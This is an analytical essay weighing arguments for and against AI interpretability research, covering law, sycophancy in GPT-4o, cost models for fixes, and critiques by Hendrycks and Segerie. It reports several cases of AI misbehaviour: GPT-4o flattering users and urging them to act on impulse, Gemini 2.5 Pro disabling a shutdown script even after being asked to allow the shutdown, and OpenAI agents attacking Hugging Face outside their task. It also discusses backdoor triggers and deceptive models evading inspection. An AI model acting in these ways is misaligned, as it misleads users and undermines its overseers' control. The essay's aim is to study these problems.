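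*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. An interpretation of activations has no such guarantee. The paper does not settle when auditors need more access.

### Krishnan's objection

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan denies that there is a "black box problem" and rejects interpretability as a requirement for AI, according to Pedeferri's (2021) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

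She begins with the word "interpretable," which people apply, roughly, to systems their users can understand. They seldom say what it would mean to understand an algorithm. They might want to understand the prediction, the internal process that produced it, or the reasons that justify it, and a method that helps with one of these may not help with the others.

Krishnan then distinguishes causes from justifications. When someone asks a person why they gave an answer, even an accurate description of their firing neurons is the wrong kind of reply. The path by which an input activates parts of a neural network does not translate neatly into reasons either. On this view, a complete description of the circuit that rejected an application could still fail to show the applicant whether the rejection was justified.

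Krishnan's last argument is that interpretability is a means to other aims, above all ethical and trustworthy AI. If so, people should state those aims directly and use whatever achieves them. In hiring, someone who wants similar selection rates can measure them. Someone who wants equally qualified people to be treated equally can compare such people or swap the names on applications, and someone who wants job-relevant criteria can check them against performance at work. Interpretability may help with some of this, but so may other tools, and a regulator who made it compulsory could end up with explanations and no improvement in fairness. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept. Pedeferri agrees that it needs a clearer definition but still considers explanations important for assessing algorithms and protecting people's rights.

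Others hold similar views. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, propose that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if they cannot readily understand it. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, want organisations to disclose what an algorithm is for, how they measure its success and what evidence they have of that success. Loi and colleagues argue that explanations of single decisions can mislead the public about a model's morally important properties, such as how it distributes errors between groups, because these properties appear only across many decisions.

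### How far each argument reaches

Krishnan's argument is strongest for disparate impact, which is a fact about outcomes. The ratio of 0.70 depends on who applied as well as on the model, so an auditor who had all the model's weights but no information about the applicants could not calculate it. Understanding how the model works wouldn't make the ratio acceptable. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) says that interpretability "yields clarity, not a guarantee".

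But her argument assumes that each aim can be met by other means, and these sometimes work poorly for stand-ins. An employer can break results down only by features it has recorded, and researchers can swap only the clues they think of, while a language model reading free text might respond to thousands of others. Researchers could use internal methods to decide where to look, for example by finding that the model reacts strongly to membership of a women's sports club. They could then edit that line in many applications and confirm the effect in the model's outputs. Interpretability would have saved them a long search, although enough random edits might have revealed the same clue.

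The distinction between causes and justifications also counts partly against Krishnan. Suppose the employer tells a group B applicant that she was rejected because she lacked the certificate. That may be a good reason to reject someone, but it does not fully explain her rejection if the model would have accepted the same application under a group A name. An honest reason must both justify the decision and have made a difference to it. Whether it made a difference is a causal question, but the employer can often answer it by resubmitting altered applications, without tracing a circuit. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, likewise defends explanations that people can follow over complete accounts of a network's computation.

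The claim that nobody can judge a model's fairness from its decisions alone is therefore wrong about disparate impact. It is more plausible when disparate treatment works through clues nobody has listed, or when nobody has collected decisions yet. Even in those cases, the argument shows that looking inside the model could help, not that it is necessary.

### What the law asks for

Together, Article 86 of the EU AI Act, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and New York City's Local Law 144 require information about the outcomes of automated decisions and the reasons for them. None of them requires anyone to examine a model's internals.

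Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly affects people in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include hiring, education and access to essential services. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must give these people "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Many employers buy screening software from a vendor and never see the model's weights, so they could not meet a duty to explain its activations.

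It is unclear when people can start using this right. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the amendment postponed the rules that classify and regulate these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are not yet in force. The amended transitional rules, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, also exempt high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

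The Omnibus also made outcome tests easier to run. An employer cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. As FPF explains, a new Article 4a lets developers and users of any AI system process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It explicitly does not require anyone to carry out such checks on systems outside the high-risk category.

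GDPR Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent, but where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Other GDPR articles also require reasons, since they entitle people to meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 86 of the EU AI Act extends to decisions in which a human takes part, but only for high-risk systems. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that this limit and the overlap with the GDPR may leave the newer right with little practical effect.

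New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit when employers use automated tools to substantially assist or replace human judgement in employment decisions. The audit assesses only outcomes, testing for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity. Employers must publish the results, but National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that they do not have to act on them. The employer in the example could publish its ratio of 0.70 and keep using the model without breaching this law. It might still face a claim under New York State's human rights law, which legislators amended in December 2025 to recognise disparate impact expressly. By contrast, an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The State Comptroller found significant gaps in enforcement of the city's law, according to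 National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

An Illinois law in force since January 2026 comes closer to regulating how a model reaches its decisions. It forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and it also bars them from using zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups. Even if an employer deletes the zip code from every application, a language model may still infer the neighbourhood from the name of a school.

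## The case that understanding is a means to better models

Most safety researchers would accept Krishnan's point that interpretability matters only as a means to other aims. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind openly accepts it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Its members want artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, to go well, and they don't much mind whether anyone still calls their work mechanistic interpretability. Even people who defend curiosity-driven research tend to do so on practical grounds. According to Orgad and colleagues, Bau defends it because nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. A commenter on the DeepMind post adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would change.

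Some researchers think interpretability is chiefly a means to better models. A better model might be more accurate, cheaper to run, more reliable or safer, so on this view safety is one quality among several. The DeepMind team agrees that interpretability is only a means but rejects this view, since it picks projects by whether they help people prepare for AGI.

Suppose researchers discover why a model loses track of long documents and use what they learned to build one that doesn't. Anyone who wants better models will call this a success. Someone who cares only about safety may think it achieves little, or that it does harm if it helps companies build powerful systems sooner.

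### Potts's defence of the field

Christopher Potts (2025) of Stanford University comes close to the view that better models are the main benefit of interpretability research in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He wrote the essay for a meeting that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire organised in August 2025. In it, he answers the objections he hears most often.

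Potts thinks deep causal theories always lead to new techniques and products. He is responding to the objection that AI is an engineering field, and engineers go by results, so understanding can wait. He grants that it may be reasonable not to invest too much in any one line of research. But he thinks that claiming AI needs no scientific theories is like claiming that epidemiology can do without genetics, or that engineers can design tall structures without modelling the wind.

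The comparisons make it plausible that AI needs theories, but they give little indication of when those theories will become useful. Before anyone could model the wind, people built bridges that stood for centuries. The comparisons also don't show that the theories must come from reading activations. A good account of how training data shape a model's behaviour would be a causal theory too, and researchers might develop much of it by training many models and comparing their answers.

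Potts also answers critics who invoke the Bitter Lesson, Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat designs built on human knowledge. By that argument, improvements from interpretability won't last if they are elaborate and hand-crafted. Potts replies that they don't have to be, and gives the example of how transformers keep track of word order. Early designs gave each token a code for its absolute position in the text, such as first or five-hundredth. Researchers studied what models learned from these codes, identified their limitations and devised schemes that scaled better, without building knowledge of grammar or the world into the model. These schemes helped make today's very long inputs possible. The example shows that analysis can lead to simple, scalable improvements, though not how often this happens.

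Potts says that interpretability guided this work "in a broad sense". He uses the term in the same sense when he credits the field with several past improvements and argues that all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. He counts this analysis as interpretability, though some of it was informal and relied on intuition and trial and error.

He ends by advising interpretability researchers to do deeper theoretical work, analyse phenomena that people care about, produce more concrete improvements to models, and "diversify away from AI safety". He hopes this will reduce the scepticism and attract more researchers. He still thinks safety matters and is optimistic that interpretability will eventually contribute to it, but he believes most gains in safety so far have come from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design.

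Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk of a particular model, he would rely in the near term on large and diverse teams of people and AIs trying to expose its weaknesses. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, partly to strengthen their tests and partly to prepare for when those tests stop working, which he considers inevitable as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial. So he accepts much of the argument from hidden aims and differs from its supporters mainly in expecting the safety benefits to come later.

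### The sycophancy of GPT-4o

Potts's main example of safety work without interpretability is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and the model became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

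The new version had generally done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' unease. Two days after completing the release, it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version.

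OpenAI's tentative explanation was that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users can favour agreeable answers.

Potts observes that, as far as the public knows, nobody discovered a circuit or traced the problem to particular weights or activations. If interpretability had played a meaningful part, he would have been convinced that combining it with safety work was going to succeed. He says people instead found the root causes through informal analysis and fixed them by improving the training and the system prompt. But by OpenAI's account, the company restored the old model while it was still working out what had gone wrong, and its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, listed better training techniques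 among the steps still to take.

What the example shows also depends on how interpretability is defined. Under Potts's broad definition, which includes informal analysis of how models learn and behave, OpenAI's analysis of its reward signals counts as interpretability, and the episode is a modest success for the field. If the term covers only the study of a model's internals, the episode is a fair example of managing without interpretability, but the field would then deserve less credit for past innovations.

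Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) draws the opposite lesson from the same events. (Goodfire develops interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this view.) The essay argues that OpenAI's tests gave the company little insight into what the update was changing inside the model. Programmers can debug ordinary software by reading error messages and inspecting the program as it runs, but developers usually respond to a misbehaving language model by retraining it with different data. With better tools, Goodfire suggests, OpenAI might have been able to trace its testers' unease to specific changes in behaviour, and those changes to their causes, before releasing the update. One candidate is model diffing, which compares the internals of two versions of a model to find what changed, even if nobody knows what to look for.

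This is a claim about what might have happened, and Goodfire doesn't report trying such a tool on the two versions of GPT-4o. Testing the model's behaviour would also have been easier. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, so it could have written a test, for instance by giving the model bad plans and counting how often it praised them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* focuses on this missing test and concludes that the company released the update prematurely. The failure was also partly one of judgement. OpenAI released the update despite a warning from its testers, and it might have discounted a warning from an interpretability tool in the same way.

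Goodfire's argument is stronger for faults nobody has thought of, because developers can't write tests for them. The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked harmless. Comparing the model's internals before and after the update might at least have suggested which test to write.

The episode also shows a problem with treating safety as one quality among others. The sycophantic model was an improvement by one of OpenAI's own measures, the approval of trial users. If a company adds up a model's qualities, enough approval can outweigh a loss of candour. OpenAI concluded afterwards that problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad "personality" should be able to block a release even when the other results look good. Good behaviour then becomes a minimum requirement, and other improvements can't make up for failing to meet it. Someone who sees interpretability mainly as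 a way to improve models can accept this requirement, but must then treat safety differently from speed or price.

### Deciding whether an insight is useful

Potts wants more concrete improvements, and Orgad and colleagues propose a way to tell when research has led to one. They call interpretability research actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. They define an action as a human decision "that would not have been taken otherwise". This is a demanding condition. For example, if OpenAI had already decided to restore the old GPT-4o when a researcher found a feature for flattery, the discovery, even if interesting, would not have guided that decision.

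They rate research on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify an action. A remark that the findings "could inform safety research" rates low, while exact instructions rate high. Validation is how strong the evidence is that the action works, judged by results that matter outside interpretability research.

Suppose a paper reports only that one direction in a model's activations is associated with flattery. This finding is low on both concreteness and validation. If the paper adds that developers should subtract this direction, and specifies the layer and the strength, it becomes concrete but remains unvalidated. To validate the proposal, someone has to try it and show that sycophancy falls. Orgad and colleagues also want the intervention to work better than ordinary methods, such as an extra sentence in the system prompt, to carry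 over to other models and settings, and to leave unrelated abilities undamaged. They complain that researchers often grade "on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with one another.

A low rating can change. In 2021, researchers described the feed-forward blocks of a transformer as a kind of memory but didn't recommend any action based on this. The idea motivated later methods for editing the facts a model has stored, which Orgad and colleagues place high on both dimensions. They therefore consider exploratory research necessary and don't ask every paper to be immediately useful.

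They do think the field rewards usefulness too little. Researchers can publish a new method without demonstrating any application, and reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. In 2025 the organisers of a workshop on actionable interpretability found that 21.8% of the submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for being insufficiently actionable.

*From Insights to Actions* (2024) measures influence more broadly, covering interpretability and other analysis of language systems. It uses a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers, a survey of 138 researchers and a manual review of 556 papers. Researchers in other areas often cited interpretability and analysis research, and many built new methods on its findings. But the most influential papers outside the field cited the findings without being driven by them. This is more influence than sceptics might expect,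 but it falls short of Potts's claim that analysis lies behind every major innovation.

Orgad and colleagues identify five areas where they think it is especially valuable to know why a model behaves as it does. Two are alignment and failures that persist or worsen as models grow, such as hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Interpretability could also allow targeted repairs to a trained model and help designers choose new architectures with less trial and error. Finally, researchers could translate technical findings into terms people can use in their work. For example, a radiologist wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant features, which a list of influential pixels doesn't show.

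Only alignment is mainly about safety, but the others affect it too. If a repair stops a medical assistant from inventing drug doses, the assistant becomes both safer and more useful, so it is artificial to count one benefit and ignore the other. Orgad and colleagues explicitly include both. They disagree with people who regard safety as the only proper goal and better performance as a "dual use" problem, in which research meant to protect people also helps companies build more powerful systems. They prefer a framework centred on the people who use models. This is a sensible way to judge whether research is useful, but it does little to answer the worry about dual use, which is that powerful systems might arrive too early and harm everyone, including people who never use them.

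### Three claims about what has to come first

Some advocates of interpretability say that understanding must come before improvement. They could mean any of three things:

1. Nobody can fix a fault without knowing its cause.
2. Fixes based on causes are cheaper and last longer than other fixes.
3. Developers should not make a model more capable until they understand it.

These claims need different kinds of support. A single counterexample refutes the claim that no fault can be fixed without knowing its cause. To find out whether fixes based on known causes take fewer resources, researchers would have to compare the resources used and the results. Whether developers should wait depends on how much risk is acceptable and who would bear it.

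### Fixing a fault without knowing its cause

Few people defend this claim without qualification. Zhang and colleagues come closest, arguing that further progress must come from understanding models' internal mechanisms. Orgad and colleagues sometimes use similar language, as does Goodfire, but both recognise that developers can retrain a model without knowing what went wrong inside it.

OpenAI's response to the sycophantic update is a counterexample, because the company ended the immediate problem by restoring an older model before it fully understood the cause. But a rollback works only if an earlier version lacks the fault, and it also discards any improvements the update made. For hallucinations, which have persisted as models have grown, developers have no fault-free version to restore.

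Finding the cause of a fault also doesn't always require looking inside the model, as a case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* illustrates. The DeepMind team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and access to a computer's command line. The model learned that the computer would shut it down before it had finished, and it could find and disable the script that would do this. It sometimes disabled the script even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation.

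The researchers began with the simplest method, reading the model's chain of thought. It suggested that Gemini was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They therefore didn't need white-box methods, which they had thought would take a lot of resources to apply to such a large model.

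The result fits the explanation well but doesn't quite prove it. A model with the goal of staying running might also have complied if it recognised the test and the prompt left no excuse for disobeying. Ruling that out would take more evidence, possibly from the model's internals. Still, the researchers found a likely cause and an effective remedy without looking inside the model.

The "cause" of a fault can also mean either whatever in training produced it or the mechanism in the finished network that carries it out. OpenAI suspected its reward signals, which are part of training. A developer can change those signals without learning which activations make a model flatter people. Interpretability deals mostly with the mechanism, although knowing the mechanism may help researchers work out which training data created it.

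### Whether fixes based on causes are worth the cost

Potts, Goodfire, and Orgad and colleagues hold versions of this claim. Orgad and colleagues argue that retraining a flawed model is expensive and may create new problems, while repairing only the components that cause the flaw could leave everything else intact. Goodfire wants "surgical edits" and more control over training.

Whether this pays depends partly on how many times developers can reuse what they learn. Suppose an ordinary fix costs 10 units and the fault returns in every new model. Finding the mechanism costs 60 units, after which a targeted fix costs only 2 per model. If A is the cost of the analysis, R the cost of an ordinary fix and c the cost of a targeted one, the analysis pays for itself after n models if

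A + nc < nR, or n > A / (R − c)

With these invented numbers, n must exceed 60 / 8 = 7.5, so the analysis becomes worthwhile for the developers with the eighth model. If it has only a 50% chance of finding anything they can use, and they otherwise go back to ordinary fixes, it is worthwhile on average only for more than 15 models. If they have to repeat the analysis for every model, it is never worthwhile, because they spend 62 units each time instead of 10.

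The calculation leaves out the harm a fault does. If ordinary fixes often fail and the fault is dangerous, an expensive analysis may be worthwhile even for one model. The calculation also leaves out what developers may learn from repeated retraining. But it explains why Orgad and colleagues put so much weight on whether findings carry over to other models. Studying a circuit that exists in only one model is a poor investment for a company that will replace the model within months.

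Sycophancy would be a good test case because it keeps coming back. In a passage Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations with Claude about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, though these two subjects were exceptions to its general findings. The figures concern a different company's model, but they suggest that the problem is bigger than one bad update to GPT-4o. They do not show whether a fix based on the internal mechanism would have lasted longer. To find out, researchers would have to apply both kinds of fix and follow the models through further training.

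Supporters of the claim concede that much of this evidence is missing. Orgad and colleagues say that people who want to build better models need decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives with little extra effort, and that many lines of research don't yet have it. They describe targeted repairs as among the field's most useful results, but "not yet fully practical". The DeepMind team has similar doubts, so it tries prompting, reading the chain of thought, and simple probes and steering before anything more elaborate. That seems a sensible way to find out whether a particular fault needs deeper analysis.

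### Waiting to understand a model before making it more capable

Taken literally, the claim that developers should wait means they should not build a more capable model until they understand the present one. Amodei has defended a weaker form since 2025, when he called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work. He therefore proposed using part of any lead over China to work on interpretability. But he also said that the race between interpretability and capability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance in understanding helps. He opposed making internal scans compulsory at that stage because it was unclear what a law should require companies to do.

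By September 2026 he had gone further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, though without halting training. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. He proposed using the extra time for interpretability, alignment, more testing and better-run operations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. He proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

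Amodei's reason for rejecting earlier calls for a pause also counts against the strict version of the claim. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then couldn't act coherently in the world, deceive people significantly or carry out cyberattacks. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, researchers sometimes need a more capable model before they can understand the dangers of capable models. The argument is a weaker defence of building more capable models now, since he describes current ones as an almost endless source of insight.

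The strict version also needs a definition of "understand", and there is no agreed answer to Nanda's question about how much of a model researchers would have to explain. Without a threshold, the rule could become a permanent ban, or developers could claim to have met it whenever they liked. Slowing down avoids this problem because governments can limit the pace of development without agreeing on when a model counts as understood, though they still have to decide how much to limit it.

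Evidence can help with part of that decision. It might show that an extra year of research makes interpretability tools much more reliable. But it can't settle how to weigh a lower risk of disaster against a year's delay in medical progress or the chance that a rival uses the year to catch up. Amodei feels the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

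Governments initially gave rivalry more weight. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Others thought the proposal didn't go nearly far enough and wanted to stop the technology altogether. They could all agree on how little anyone understands current models and still disagree about what to do.

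The case for better models can also conflict with the case for waiting. If understanding a model makes it easier to improve, success in interpretability will tend to speed up the progress that Amodei wants to slow. He has encouraged this by urging rival companies to invest more in interpretability. The effect on safety depends on whether a discovery helps developers detect and correct dangerous behaviour more than it helps them build the next, less understood model.

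## The case against relying on interpretability

The arguments for interpretability all assume that researchers can learn enough about a model's internals to justify the effort. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt this, at least for attempts to reverse-engineer a model from its neurons and circuits.

### Whether a model is too complex to explain

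Hendrycks and Hiscott regard a language model as a complex system, whose behaviour arises from vast numbers of weak interactions between its parts. People who study such systems rarely start with the smallest parts. Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing molecules, and psychologists explain behaviour without measuring each neuron's contribution. People can't fully explain even their own choices, and a driver often can't say why they picked one parking space over the next. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it is only an assumption that models reach their answers by steps a person could follow.

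Critics also argue that leading models are too large to be captured in an explanation someone can keep in mind. The weights of such a model take up terabytes, while an explanation of that kind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, so it would have to compress the model by a factor of about a billion. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model.

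But no one person has to understand the whole explanation. In a comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a full explanation of a model with a trillion weights would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. One person reading 250 words a minute would need more than three working years to finish it, but a team could divide it up or use software to find the pages relevant to a particular question. Programmers already maintain large programs that none of them has read in full. Writing the explanation would be far harder than reading it. Greenblatt thought researchers would have to be able to explain almost any randomly chosen part of the model very well, and in 2023 he considered them very far from being able to do so.

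A partial explanation may also be useful. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, asked whether studying a model's smallest parts was as unhelpful as studying a person's individual neurons. Nanda answered that chemotherapy works by targeting cells that divide quickly, even though cells are tiny compared with bodies. He added that no atom corresponds to the economic forces in wartime Britain, but a model sometimes has a direction in its activations for something that abstract. Researchers can also rerun a network with only one activation changed, which nobody can do with a brain. Nanda granted that the field has been too attached to one level of description.

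Potts adds that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed systems that people built. This is only half right, because people designed the architecture and the training procedure but not the weights. Still, biologists have learned a lot of useful things without fully explaining any organism.

Some philosophers see the importance of the whole system as a reason to pursue interpretability. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) criticise explanations that divide a model into pieces without showing how it works as a whole. They think safety requires understanding the whole, and they recommend mechanistic interpretability as the way to achieve this.

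### The rare cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases is harder to answer. Much of a model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers, and a short explanation leaves these out first. Dangerous failures often happen in these situations. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts what a model will do in 99.9% of conversations, and the model has 10 million conversations a day. The explanation will be wrong about 10,000 of them every day, and its high average accuracy doesn't guarantee that those 10,000 are harmless.

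The same gap can appear in a dictionary of features. Researchers can train a model to behave normally until it sees a trigger, such as a particular phrase. If they then train a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations from text without the trigger, they shouldn't expect it to find a feature for the hidden behaviour, because nothing in that text would have activated one.

Ordinary tests also miss rare cases, so this argument doesn't favour them over interpretability. Researchers could also use a model's internals to look for rare cases instead of summarising common ones. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, suggests that interpretability tools might identify what an answer depends on, so that testers can design situations that change it. For example, if the tools show that a model's refusal to discuss lethal doses depends on whether it classifies the user as a doctor, testers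 can falsely claim to be doctors. This would help with rare cases related to something the tools have already found, but not with a trigger that nobody suspects.

### The record so far, and what the critics prefer

Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from more than a decade of interpretability research "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers, so the maps can't have depended much on what those layers had learned. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model. The pattern vanished when they switched to another collection of text. DeepMind researchers spent months locating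 the components that a model called Chinchilla used for one task, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also mention the disappointing results of sparse autoencoders.

Nanda gives Wiblin a similar example from research he admires. In one paper, Bau's group changed a model's stored knowledge so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, as if the researchers had replaced the old fact. Later work suggested that they had added a new fact so strong that it drowned out the old one. When a user said they loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model answered Rome. Both explanations had fitted the first results. The difference matters for safety because a developer might believe that a model has lost dangerous knowledge that is only suppressed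 and fairly easy to recover.

These examples justify scepticism about new findings, but they are weaker evidence that the research can't succeed. Saliency maps came from work on image classifiers and don't try to reverse-engineer an algorithm, so their failure is weak evidence against research on circuits in language models. The field was also small until recently, growing from a handful of researchers to hundreds in the five years before Nanda's interview in July 2025. Researchers testing interpretability methods exposed several of the mistakes.

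Hendrycks and Hiscott still favour looking inside models, but they prefer representation engineering, which starts with patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers find a pattern that corresponds to a trait such as honesty and strengthen or suppress it. This is close to the probing and steering described earlier, so it counts as interpretability in the broad sense. They prefer this approach partly because models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that a model's organisation matters more than any single component. Hendrycks helped develop the approach, and he reports using it to make models more honest, more resistant to attack and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects.

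Shah says circuit research has found that models often contain several algorithms for the same task, which vary in strength and are spread across the network. This might be why a model can lose a layer and still work. If so, circuit research helps explain the pattern that Hendrycks and Hiscott cite against it.

### Segerie's objections

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, wrote *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* in response to Nanda's list of ways the research could make AI safer. He argues that for almost any goal on the list, people would probably do better without interpretability.

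Segerie doubts that interpretability helps anyone predict what future models will do. Its supporters point to induction heads, attention components that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. These appear suddenly during training, and the model's ability to copy repeated text jumps at the same time. But researchers could detect the jump just by asking the model to copy random tokens at different stages of training. They learned which components were involved by examining the internals, but only after the jump had happened. Similarly, researchers observed grokking, in which a network that seems to have merely memorised its training examples abruptly starts solving new ones, before they could explain it. Segerie looked for a prediction that interpretability had made possible in advance and couldn't find one.

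On deception, Segerie relied partly on the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who had described eight levels of progress in interpretability. Segerie judged that the field had reached level 2 and that only levels 7 and 8 would help against deceptive models. Hubinger had also argued that a model might be disposed to deceive people without currently planning to. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, and a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for that either. It might only have concluded that obeying its overseers is generally a good way to gain influence. Someone who inspected the model before release would then find no plan to deceive people, because it wouldn't have formed one yet.

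Segerie adds that an AI agent may do some of its "thinking" outside the network. If it has learned to look up and follow instructions in a recipe book, its behaviour depends on the book, and nobody can learn the book's contents by studying the agent's weights.

Both objections are strong against a single inspection before release, but weaker against a monitor that reads the model's activations while it is working. If the agent looks up dangerous instructions, the network has to process them before the agent can follow them, and a monitor could look for signs of trouble then. It might still miss those signs or raise the alarm too late.

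Segerie thinks that even a complete list of a model's features wouldn't show whether the model was safe. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are three different things. A feature for sycophancy, for example, may only help a model recognise flattery in other people's writing. This is Bau's distinction between the information a network has and the information it uses.

The replies to Segerie were mostly about how to judge unfinished research. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed with asking for applications in advance. He wrote that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that interpretability was the clearest route to a principled understanding of deep learning. This argument is weaker than it seems, because people remember the obscure research that proved useful and forget the rest. Abram Demski, who works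 on the theory of AI alignment, thought that much of the essay showed only that existing work was unimpressive, and that researchers could respond by doing better work. Shah objected that some of Segerie's complaints would apply equally to every method of building aligned models.

Segerie reviewed his essay around the start of 2025 and rated how likely he now thought its claims were to be right. He was still glad he had written it, "even if some of the claims are now incorrect".

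| Claim in the 2023 essay | Segerie's later verdict |
|---|---|
| Interpretability is a poor way to predict future systems | Correct (over 90%) |
| Its successes can give a false sense of control | Probably correct (70–90%) |
| Most goals are easier to reach without it | Unsure (30–70%), but "basically right" so far |
| Using it to audit models for deception is out of reach | Unsure (30–70%), and too strongly worded |
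| Researchers could not list a model's features | Unsure (30–70%), "maybe wrong" |
| Useful findings would be too dangerous to publish | Wrong (under 10%) |

Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, although he thought large problems remained. Representation engineering also impressed him, and he now thought he had been overconfident in dismissing control through a model's activations as little more than a new kind of prompting. He proposed a narrower claim about deception, that auditing for it without interpretability "is currently much simpler". The first major audits had come from prompting models and analysing their behaviour. He still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal on a realistic task.

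The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it concerns a particular moment. It is a good reason for a developer who has to audit a model now to start with behavioural tests, but it doesn't settle whether to fund ten more years of research. Segerie was also concerned about how many people were working on interpretability. At the end of one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were on the subject. Ngo strongly disagreed with the essay but agreed that new researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

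### The Bitter Lesson

Some critics expect simple methods with more computing power to make insights from interpretability obsolete, an argument Potts has already answered. It comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which draws on 70 years of AI research. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

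In each case, according to Sutton, building in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies researchers, but progress then levels off and a method that can use much more computation overtakes the hand-built approach. If he is right, a developer who studies how a model does arithmetic and designs a better circuit by hand will probably lose to one who trains a larger model.

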